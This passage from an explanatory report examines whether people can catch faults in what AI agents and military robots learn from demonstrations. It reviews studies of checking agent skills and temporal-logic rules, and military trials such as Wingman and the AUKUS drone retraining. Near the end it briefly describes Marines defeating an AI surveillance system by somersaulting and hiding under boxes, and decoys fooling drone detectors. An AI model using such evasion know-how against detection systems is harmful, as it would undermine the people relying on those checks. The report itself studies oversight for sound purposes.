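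These products turn the recording into a "skill," a set of written instructions that the agent consults when it repeats the job. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* says a skill covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. Anthropic's version shows a card with buttons to save or dismiss the proposed skill. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* tells users to expand a heading on the card to read the skill before they decide, which means a user can save a skill without reading it.

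The instructions are in ordinary language, which is an improvement on "CharWeight." Both companies also encourage users to supply what a recording leaves out. OpenAI suggests that before recording, users state the goal and the inputs that may vary, and that afterwards they add hidden preferences. Anthropic advises people to talk while they work, because the screen doesn't show why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. A clerk who said "now I need Smith's number" would probably have settled the question of row 3. But people tend not to explain what seems obvious to them, so the clerk might not mention Smith.

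CoScripter's old problem remains because the agent interprets the skill afresh each time. If the skill says "copy the number from row 3, Smith" and row 3 now belongs to Jones, the agent may notice the change and look for Smith, or it may copy Jones's number, and the clerk can't tell from the text which it will do.

Neither company's instructions include figures on how often users catch a mistake before saving a skill, and research on similar systems has mostly measured other things. *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) describes a method that produced skills from 350 recorded demonstrations. The method had to separate the rules of a workflow from details of one occasion, as in the choice between "Smith" and "row 3." The skills raised agents' average scores by about 3 to 11 points on two sets of computer tasks. This suggests that the method often chooses well, but no user had to spot the cases where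 it chose badly. *ALLOY* (2025) presents a system that shows the learned workflow as an editable diagram. In a user study, the system captured what people wanted better than written prompts or workflows they built by hand, but that result doesn't measure whether people can find a fault.

Studies of people who check an agent's work are more relevant, and their results are mixed at best. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a computer. People missed small but important errors when shown a long display of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

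People may also not realize how little they are checking. In the first part of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people talked about their everyday use of AI. They could describe having checked less carefully, but they did not necessarily notice it at the time. It is therefore hard to rely on users to know when to slow down.

Careful reading doesn't catch every fault either. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) found that several scientists read AI-written code line by line. In logs of the scientists' work, some users appeared to miss errors or odd behavior, including one of the line-by-line readers.

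### Judging a rule for capture the flag

Computer code describes steps, but a specification for a robot more often describes limits on what it may do. Researchers frequently write these limits in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Several methods learn temporal logic formulas from data, and papers about these methods often call the formulas interpretable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, set out to test that claim as part of a project to let operators, especially military ones, teach robots directly.

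In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable to people. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

They then had 62 people judge rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue robot had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red one. Some games had no red robots, and in the others they never moved. The rules were in signal temporal logic, or STL, which works with numerical quantities such as position. An invented rule for such a game shows the notation:

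F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home) ∧ G[0,30](away from red)

F ("finally") means that something is true at some moment in the interval, G ("globally") means that it is true at every moment, and ∧ means "and." The robot must therefore be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, be at home at some point in the first 30, and stay away from red throughout.

That looks like a description of winning, but it isn't. If the robot starts at home, it has already satisfied the middle part at step 0. It can walk to the flag, stand there until the game ends and obey the whole rule. To guarantee a win, the rule has to put the return after the flag:

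F[0,20](at the flag ∧ F[0,10](at home)) ∧ G[0,30](away from red)

Now the robot must be at home within 10 steps of some moment when it is at the flag.

The participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed a rule would win, and had three possible answers:

- **Valid.** Every plan that obeys the rule wins, as with the corrected rule above.
- **Invalid because no plan can obey it.** This would be true of both rules above if the flag were 25 steps away.
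- **Invalid because blue can lose.** At least one plan obeys the rule and loses, as with the robot that stays at the flag.

After an introduction to the notation and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60. The rules were shown as a raw formula, an English translation with one statement per line, or a decision tree. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorer received a $25 bonus.

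They answered 45 percent of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33 percent. Half of the rules were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, which is above the 45 percent average.

The format made no significant difference to how well people did, though they tended to prefer the English version. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. In English, the invented rule is "be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, and be at home at some point in the first 30," and it is still easy to miss that the robot starts at home.

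### The tendency to approve

People were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

That shortcut fails because a single losing plan proves a rule invalid, but a bad rule usually allows many winning plans too, so finding one proves almost nothing. For example, the invented rule lets a robot fetch the flag and bring it straight home. Picturing that plan, like watching one clean crossing at a gravel bank, gives almost no evidence that the rule is valid.

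Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from another team's study of linear temporal logic, a related language. In that study, students and researchers who already knew the language judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did much better than the capture-the-flag players, which is expected because their question was easier and had two possible answers. But they found sequences that broke the formula harder to judge than sequences that satisfied it.

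For an operator, approving a faulty program is a worse mistake than rejecting a sound one, because it can mean losing a robot rather than a few minutes. A score that counts both mistakes equally, such as the 45 percent, doesn't reflect this difference.

### Confidence when checking rules

The capture-the-flag players rated their confidence after every answer, and they were only slightly more confident when they were right. The effect size was 0.09, meaning the two averages were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A difference that small would give an operator little help in deciding which of their own judgments to act on.

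The 13 people familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include temporal logic, scored only somewhat higher than the others. They were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If an army had such an expert approve its robots' rules, it would get a slightly better judgment but could learn little from how sure the expert was.

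It could learn little from the beginners' confidence either, because a clerk who feels certain about "row 3" would sound the same as one who feels certain about "Smith".

### Drawing the robot's path before answering

In 2024, researchers at Lincoln Laboratory tried to get people to think harder about the rules. They used active learning, an idea from education in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. Here, people drew paths the robot might take.

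The game was simpler than in the first experiment, but the rules were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49. Blue won by reaching a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red piece, and the red pieces did not move. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The researchers compared three groups. A control group read the rule and answered. A second group had to draw evidence before answering. They drew three winning paths that obeyed the rule to answer "valid," or one losing path that obeyed it to answer "invalid." A third group did the same, but software checked every path and rejected those that broke the rule.

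| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read and answer | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, even after the researchers excluded eight people who gave up on the task. So people who drew paths took about twice as long, with little or no gain in accuracy, at least in a single session.

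The number of possible answers had fallen from three in the first experiment to two, so the rise from 45 to 65 percent is also not evidence that people had improved. If people were equally accurate on good and bad rules, an approval would multiply the odds that a rule was good by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. A soldier who initially gave a rule an even chance of being safe would be 65 percent sure after one approval.

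The drawings help explain why the exercise failed. People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rule when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. Someone who approved an invalid rule and drew three winning paths that obeyed it had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but had not found the losing path it allowed. Some people who correctly rejected a rule had drawn a losing path that the rule did not allow. In the group without feedback, 34 percent of all paths broke the rule.

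One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get tagged, this person checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. The participant was looking for a losing plan, even though the requirement to draw three wins encouraged people to look for winning ones.

Some results from the first experiment did not reappear. People were not significantly worse at judging invalid rules, and familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference, though only seven participants rated themselves as familiar. Every invalid rule now had the same answer, which may have affected these results. Confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy, as it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group.

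### In defense of readable rules

Supporters of written rules can fairly object that the participants were working with a grid game of capture the flag and had no job experience to draw on. A soldier who reads a rule about streams knows what happens to a robot in deep water. Siu and colleagues themselves decline to apply their figures to real robots.

This objection is strongest for faults like the gravel rule. To reject "cross where there is gravel," the soldier only has to notice that the rule is about the wrong thing. The Lincoln Laboratory participants had the much harder task of considering every plan that a rule allowed. Neither experiment tested whether people can spot an irrelevant condition in a short rule about their own work, and they may well be good at it. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) cites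 earlier studies in which seeing a program's structure helped non-programmers inspect its logic and edit the right part.

The objection is weaker for faults of omission, such as a rule that doesn't require the robot to bring the flag home, because there is no odd word to notice. Familiar subjects can even make omissions harder to see. Siu and colleagues describe research in which trained computer scientists, reading formulas about real things, fell back on everyday reasoning instead of logic. A soldier who reads "reach the far bank and stay out of deep water" may assume that the robot must keep its load dry, because any soldier would. The experiment was also easier than real work in some ways, since its rules were no longer than a paragraph and Siu told MIT News (2023) that real systems need much longer ones.

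A second defense is that the notation was new to most participants, who had less than an hour to learn it and might have done better after a month. But the English versions, which had no notation, did not significantly improve accuracy, and people who knew formal methods scored only somewhat higher. A course in logic would probably help people read the symbols more than it would help them find the losing plan. Siu and colleagues also describe a study in which students taking a class on formal specifications correctly interpreted 89 percent of symbols but only 63 percent of incomplete operations. Practice at finding flaws in rules, which auditors and lawyers get, might be more useful, but neither experiment tested it.

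The best defense is that people don't have to do the checking. Once a person has stated the goal, a program called a model checker can search for a plan that satisfies

rule ∧ not goal.

If a computer search finds a plan that follows the rule but misses the goal, that plan is a counterexample. If it has checked every possible plan and found none, the rule guarantees the goal. For the invented capture-the-flag rule, the search would return the plan in which the robot walks to the flag and stays there. A computer could have answered the questions in both experiments this way, since the researchers had defined exactly what counted as a win. They had people answer because real goals are often hard to write down.

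This could be very valuable to the soldier. Suppose the learned rule is "cross where there is gravel" and the soldier states the goal as "never enter water deeper than 40 centimeters." The model checker would return a deep place with gravel on its bank, even if the soldier had never thought about gravel.

But it would do so only if its model of the area included such a place. A model built from the streams near camp would mislead it, just as that model would mislead a robot estimating its own readiness. The rule must also actually control the robot. If a neural network steers the robot and the rule only summarizes the network's behavior, a proof about the rule does not cover the network.

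The goal is also a written rule, and the soldier can get it wrong in the same ways. But a short goal is easier to check than a long policy, and a counterexample is easier to judge than either because it is a single case. For example, the soldier can look at a picture of the robot in a pool, with water up to its sensors, and reject that behavior. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs beside a rule, and having people choose among several rules instead of approving or rejecting one. Both suggestions resemble the questions in FlashProg, which people used twice as often as the program viewer.

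## What military trials have measured

Most people in the experiments so far taught or judged machines in short sessions and lost nothing if they were wrong. A soldier may be short of sleep, working to a deadline and at risk of losing a robot by misjudging it. This could make soldiers worse at finding faults than volunteers or growers, though training and discipline could also make them better.

No public military trial has measured whether operators can detect that a robot has learned the wrong thing. The trials do show who changes military robots, what they change and what armies choose to measure. Three of the trials below took place under AUKUS, the defense partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

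| Trial | Who taught or retrained the system | What changed | What the organizers measured or set out to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingman armed robot, US, October 2018 | Nobody, though engineers adjusted its software | Some settings | Gunnery scores and the crews' opinions |
| AUKUS drones, UK, April 2023 | Research and operator teams, with no names given | Which targets the drones recognized | No figures published |
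| AUKUS robotic vehicles, Australia, late 2023 | No retraining reported | No learned change reported | Whether vehicles finished missions and stayed connected |
| AUKUS drones, US, 2024 | A joint AI team | Which targets the drones recognized | No figures published |
| US Navy robotics course, 2025 | Trainees | Which objects a detector recognized | The detector's accuracy and trainees' answers to a quiz |
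| Army humanoid competition, September 2026 | No teaching by soldiers reported | No learned change reported | How mature commercial technology is |
| Army ground robots, Fort Knox, October 2026 | No teaching by soldiers reported | No learned change reported | Possible military uses and technical problems |

### Operating, relabeling and demonstrating

News reports often say soldiers are "training" robots when the soldiers are doing one of three different jobs. Operating a robot means steering it, giving it a route or approving what it finds, and leaves its policy unchanged. Relabeling means marking what a detector, a program that finds objects in camera images, missed or got wrong, which changes what the robot recognizes. Demonstrating a task changes what the robot does.

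Relabeling in the field dates back to at least 2017, when *ClickBAIT* described a drone whose operator could reject the detector's answer and start a round of training on that one image. The drone would then use the updated detector on the next image. *Tactical agility for AI-enabled multi-domain operations* (Sturzinger, George and Satyanarayanan, 2023) describes a later system in which a person guides the retraining from small computing centers near the front. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *DIU Contract Advances Rapid Edge AI Retraining for Counter-Drone Systems* (2026), a US defense contract is meant to let operators flag a detector's errors and install a retrained version within hours instead of the usual weeks.

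A relabeled detector can learn the wrong thing too. If every truck that an operator labels is parked under a camouflage net, the detector may learn to look for nets. An operator who corrects one image and sees the right answer on the next learns as little about what the detector looks for as the soldier learned about the robot from a clean crossing beside gravel. The fault is easier to find in a detector than in a driving policy, because a tester can run a new detector on thousands of stored pictures in minutes, including pictures of nets without trucks and of trucks without nets. A new driving policy has to be tried at real streams or in a trusted simulator. Even if soldiers could safely relabel detectors in an afternoon, they might not be able to teach a robot to cross streams as quickly.

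In the Army's experiments, such as the road-edge driving and the maze, demonstrations changed how a robot moved. There is no public record of soldiers doing the teaching, either in those experiments or under the river-crossing plan.

### What the Wingman crews understood

The most detailed public evidence comes from a trial of a robot that did not learn. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) had four soldiers and four marines operate an armed, uncrewed Humvee at Fort Benning, Georgia (*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*). Each crew controlled it from a second Humvee, which an engineer drove for both crews. The crews trained in a classroom, in a simulator and on the range, all within the same week.

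The robot was supposed to turn its gun toward targets and track them by itself, but that software was off on the real vehicle, so the gunners steered the weapon by hand. The driver could either steer the robot or mark a route for it to follow. The trial therefore gives no evidence about robots learning the wrong lessons, but it shows how well soldiers and marines understood an unfamiliar robot after a few days.

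They felt they understood it fairly well. All eight were confident in using the displays, and three had no suggestions for improving the training. Two wanted more practice with the real vehicles, and one wanted a fuller introduction to the weapon and the vehicle. Two asked for more varied courses and targets because, in Schaefer and colleagues' summary of their comments, "overtraining a single scenario can overbuild confidence." That warning was about their own practice, but it applies equally well to ten crossings near camp.

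On the first day, both crews also noticed that the gun jumped when they switched it to fire. The engineers explained that pressing a switch on the handle while the weapon was disarmed put it into a surveillance mode, which raised the gun but not the camera. They had designed it that way without knowing that crews disarm a weapon after every engagement, and even between targets. They then turned the mode off.

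This is good evidence that people who know the job can expose faults just by working as usual. But the crews could see only that the gun jumped, and needed an engineer to tell them the rule behind it. If the robot had learned the behavior from demonstrations, even the engineers might not have known the rule.

Technical errors could also keep operators from noticing that a robot had learned the wrong thing. Schaefer and colleagues list 32 problems from the week's runs, 24 of them technical errors, including misfires, frozen screens and lost connections. If a robot turned toward deep water just after its crew had lost contact with it twice, the crew might well blame the radio rather than what the robot had learned.

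The gunnery scores also show why success in rehearsal is weak evidence about harder conditions. On the last day, the soldiers scored 677 out of 700 without ammunition but 563 with live ammunition. The marines scored 579 without ammunition and 327 with it. Equipment faults caused part of the gap. The robot also had to stay still during live fire, so ammunition wasn't the only difference between the two exercises.

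### Who retrained the AUKUS drones

The AUKUS trial of April 2023 sounds much closer to a soldier teaching a robot. At Upavon, on Salisbury Plain in England, drones and ground vehicles looked for military targets such as tanks. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) lists "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" among the trial's world firsts. "At the edge" means on or near the drones instead of in a distant data center.

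The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) describes retraining drones' detectors to recognize new targets. Its opening summary refers to "vehicles retrained in flight," but the rest of the release doesn't describe any change in how the drones flew, and nothing in it suggests that anyone taught a drone by demonstration.

It is less clear who did the retraining. More than 70 military personnel, civilian officials and contractors took part. In the UK release, Australian official Hugh Jeffrey credits "research and operator teams" with developing and testing the models together. Most of the organizations the release lists are research laboratories, government technical bodies and suppliers. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* noted at the time that details of the scenarios were limited.

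The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports that an "AUKUS AI team" retrained the AI and put it on the drones in the 2024 trial. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) describes a core team on the ground that worked on the target-detection models. The accounts of the 2023 trial are less clear, but a technical team probably did the work then too, perhaps with help from operators. There is no sign that the person controlling a drone retrained its AI alone.

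None of these official accounts gives the detectors' accuracy before and after retraining, which matters because a detector can get better at recognizing a new vehicle while getting worse at recognizing an old one. The trials showed that a team could change a detector during a mission, but they didn't measure how often the team made the right change.

Between the two drone trials, the partners tested robotic vehicles in South Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) describes a test of whether vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected in a contested environment. The UK government says the aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors. The trial looked for faults that an enemy could cause in a working system, not for mistakes the vehicles had learned from a teacher.

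### A Navy course in training detectors

A training program for the US Navy came closest to testing what people understand about a model they have trained. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week robotics course that ran twice, with 13 trainees each time. The course included lessons on how AI systems fail. One purpose was to help trainees recognize when a detector was failing because its training pictures did not match its surroundings, a problem similar to the gravel example.

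The second course ended in a competition between trainees and five intelligence specialists from the military who had not taken it. Each person sent a robot on three-minute runs through a room containing objects such as footballs, labeled pictures from its camera and used them to train a detector. The researchers scored each detector by F1, which counts both missed objects and false reports:

F1 = 2 × correct reports / (2 × correct reports + false reports + missed objects).

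A detector that found eight footballs, missed two and reported two that weren't there would score 16 / 20 = 0.8. The researchers tried a range of confidence thresholds for reporting an object and used the detector's best score.

In a separate quiz, participants read about problems in a naval setting and answered what had caused them or what to do. In one problem, engineers had written vague reports about landing gear, and the right answer was that a model trained on those reports might not learn useful patterns. People who did better on the quiz also tended to train better detectors, with a correlation of 0.61. With only ten people, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

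The competition tested whether people could train a detector and whether they could diagnose faults in invented examples. They did not have to find a fault in their own detector or predict where it would fail. A detector that had learned the color of the floor around the footballs could also get a high F1 score if the test pictures came from the same room. Researchers could follow up by moving the footballs to a different floor and asking each trainee beforehand how the detector would perform.

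### The Army's robots in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the US Army was adding robotics expertise to its units, mostly by creating specialists. On October 2, ten warrant officers, who are technical experts, became the first graduates of a 19-week course for robotics technicians. They learned AI skills, wrote code and worked with drones and ground robots (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). Candidates first had to pass a test of basic coding and robotics.

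These graduates have more in common with engineers than with the soldier at the stream. Their job is to advise commanders on the use of robots, and the U.S. Army's *Forging Overmatch* also lists planning and coordinating that use among their duties. But a technician in the same brigade could be a good independent tester, because they would be close enough to know the local streams and unlikely to have given the demonstrations.

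Other new roles follow the same pattern. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* describes a core group of uniformed AI experts who will also support robotics. The Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* covers a three-week pilot course in which leaders practice commanding units that include robots. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, soldiers will spend less time steering drones and more time supervising them and validating AI recommendations. It is still unclear how well they can do this.

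On October 15, four autonomous ground vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026) report in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that one vehicle climbed a hill and stopped when it spotted a possible target, and two others moved up to support it before a simulated rocket strike. An operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. Checking each find gives the person operating the robots a chance to catch a false target, but not to learn why the vehicle picked it.

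The Army's humanoid robot competition, xTechHumanoid, had even less to do with soldiers teaching robots. Its purpose was to find promising commercial technology and set a technical baseline. It drew 103 proposals, and nine of the ten finalists showed their technology at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on September 9 and 10, according to Sun Media's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家* (2026). Internetua's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) lists five winners, only one of them for a humanoid robot. Two others built power systems, one built touch sensors for fingertips, and one wrote software that turns a commander's intent into robot actions.

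### What could help soldiers find a wrong lesson

Some evidence suggests that knowing the task helps operators, since the Wingman crews exposed the jumping gun by following their usual drill. But the horticultural workers also knew their job well, and choosing their own tests helped them little. An operator who knows how to cross a stream can more easily recognize a bad crossing than guess that the robot is responding to gravel.

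There is also some evidence that rehearsal helps people operate a robot. Over four days, the soldiers' score without ammunition rose from 519 to 677 and the marines' from 477 to 579. Nobody has tested whether rehearsal also helps people notice that a robot has learned the wrong thing. It could, because a commander can order soldiers to rehearse a crossing at a mud bank, while a grower who is behind with the day's trays can skip a test that seems unnecessary.

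A chain of review has shown that it can respond to failures people can see. In the Wingman trial, the commander authorized each engagement, the gunner pulled the trigger, and a live-fire engagement stopped after the weapon fired too high. Whether a second person would catch a hidden fault depends on what that person looks at. Suppose the teacher and a sergeant would each catch 40 percent of faulty robots. If their judgments are independent, together they catch

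1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64 percent.

If the operator and the sergeant watch only the same crossings near camp, they will miss the same faults, so having the sergeant watch too adds nothing. No public trial has measured whether this happens.

### What could make it harder

Operators' lack of time is well documented. The Wingman crews had 50 seconds to deal with each set of targets, and one comment from the trial was that most firefights are over in ten seconds. Teaching would normally happen between fights, but time may be short then too. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues want the Australian Army to be able to create, check and install an update within 24 to 72 hours.

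Twenty-four hours is enough time to check a detector on stored pictures, but it is short for testing a robot that crosses streams. Nonstop testing would allow 144 ten-minute crossings, and even if all of them succeeded, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would still be about 2 percent.

Soldiers probably lack places to test what a robot has learned, but this has not been measured. The Wingman crews worked on one range, and some of them asked for more variety. In war, the stream a robot has to cross may be one that nobody on the soldier's side has reached. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) reports that General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, wanted robots instead of soldiers to make first contact with the enemy at places such as river crossings. A robot used this way would be working where its teacher had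 been least able to test it.

There is little evidence about fatigue and overload. Schaefer and colleagues list stress, workload and fatigue among the possible causes of robot misuse, but their published results include no measure of fatigue. The crews reported no information overload and asked for more information, and the robot's driver often had too little to do. A week on a range is a poor guide to how crews would perform after a month in the field, so it remains unknown how exhaustion affects people's ability to judge a robot they have taught.

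The best-documented difficulty is that enemies change the conditions. West and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, because the system had not learned to recognize people who behaved that way. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian forces used new camouflage and decoys that confused the detectors on Ukrainian drones. Soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained the detectors on new pictures, and within days the drones could find Russian positions again.

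The Ukrainian case shows that soldiers can notice when a system stops working and help fix it under wartime pressure. But West and colleagues warn that nobody had a formal process for checking these changes, and that units could end up with different versions of the system. They propose specialist teams and local test setups, with limits on what a unit may change. They say the Australian Army's current rules allow soldiers to adapt, "but not to adapt their equipment."

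Random testing is also less useful when there is an enemy. The robot with the gravel rule would fail at about a quarter of randomly chosen streams, but an enemy who worked out the rule could block the safe crossings or dump gravel beside a deep pool, and the robot might then fail every time. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models* proposes an alarm for when a detector's performance starts to deteriorate. The alarm could help after the enemy changes something, but it would not warn of a rule that had always been wrong and had not yet caused a failure.

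A unit could look for such rules before an enemy finds them by asking another squad to make the soldier's robot fail. The marines under the cardboard boxes found the system's weakness while trying to get past it, which gave them good reason to try things its designers had not thought of. A squad with the same goal would have little reason to test the robot first in the gravel-banked shallows near camp.
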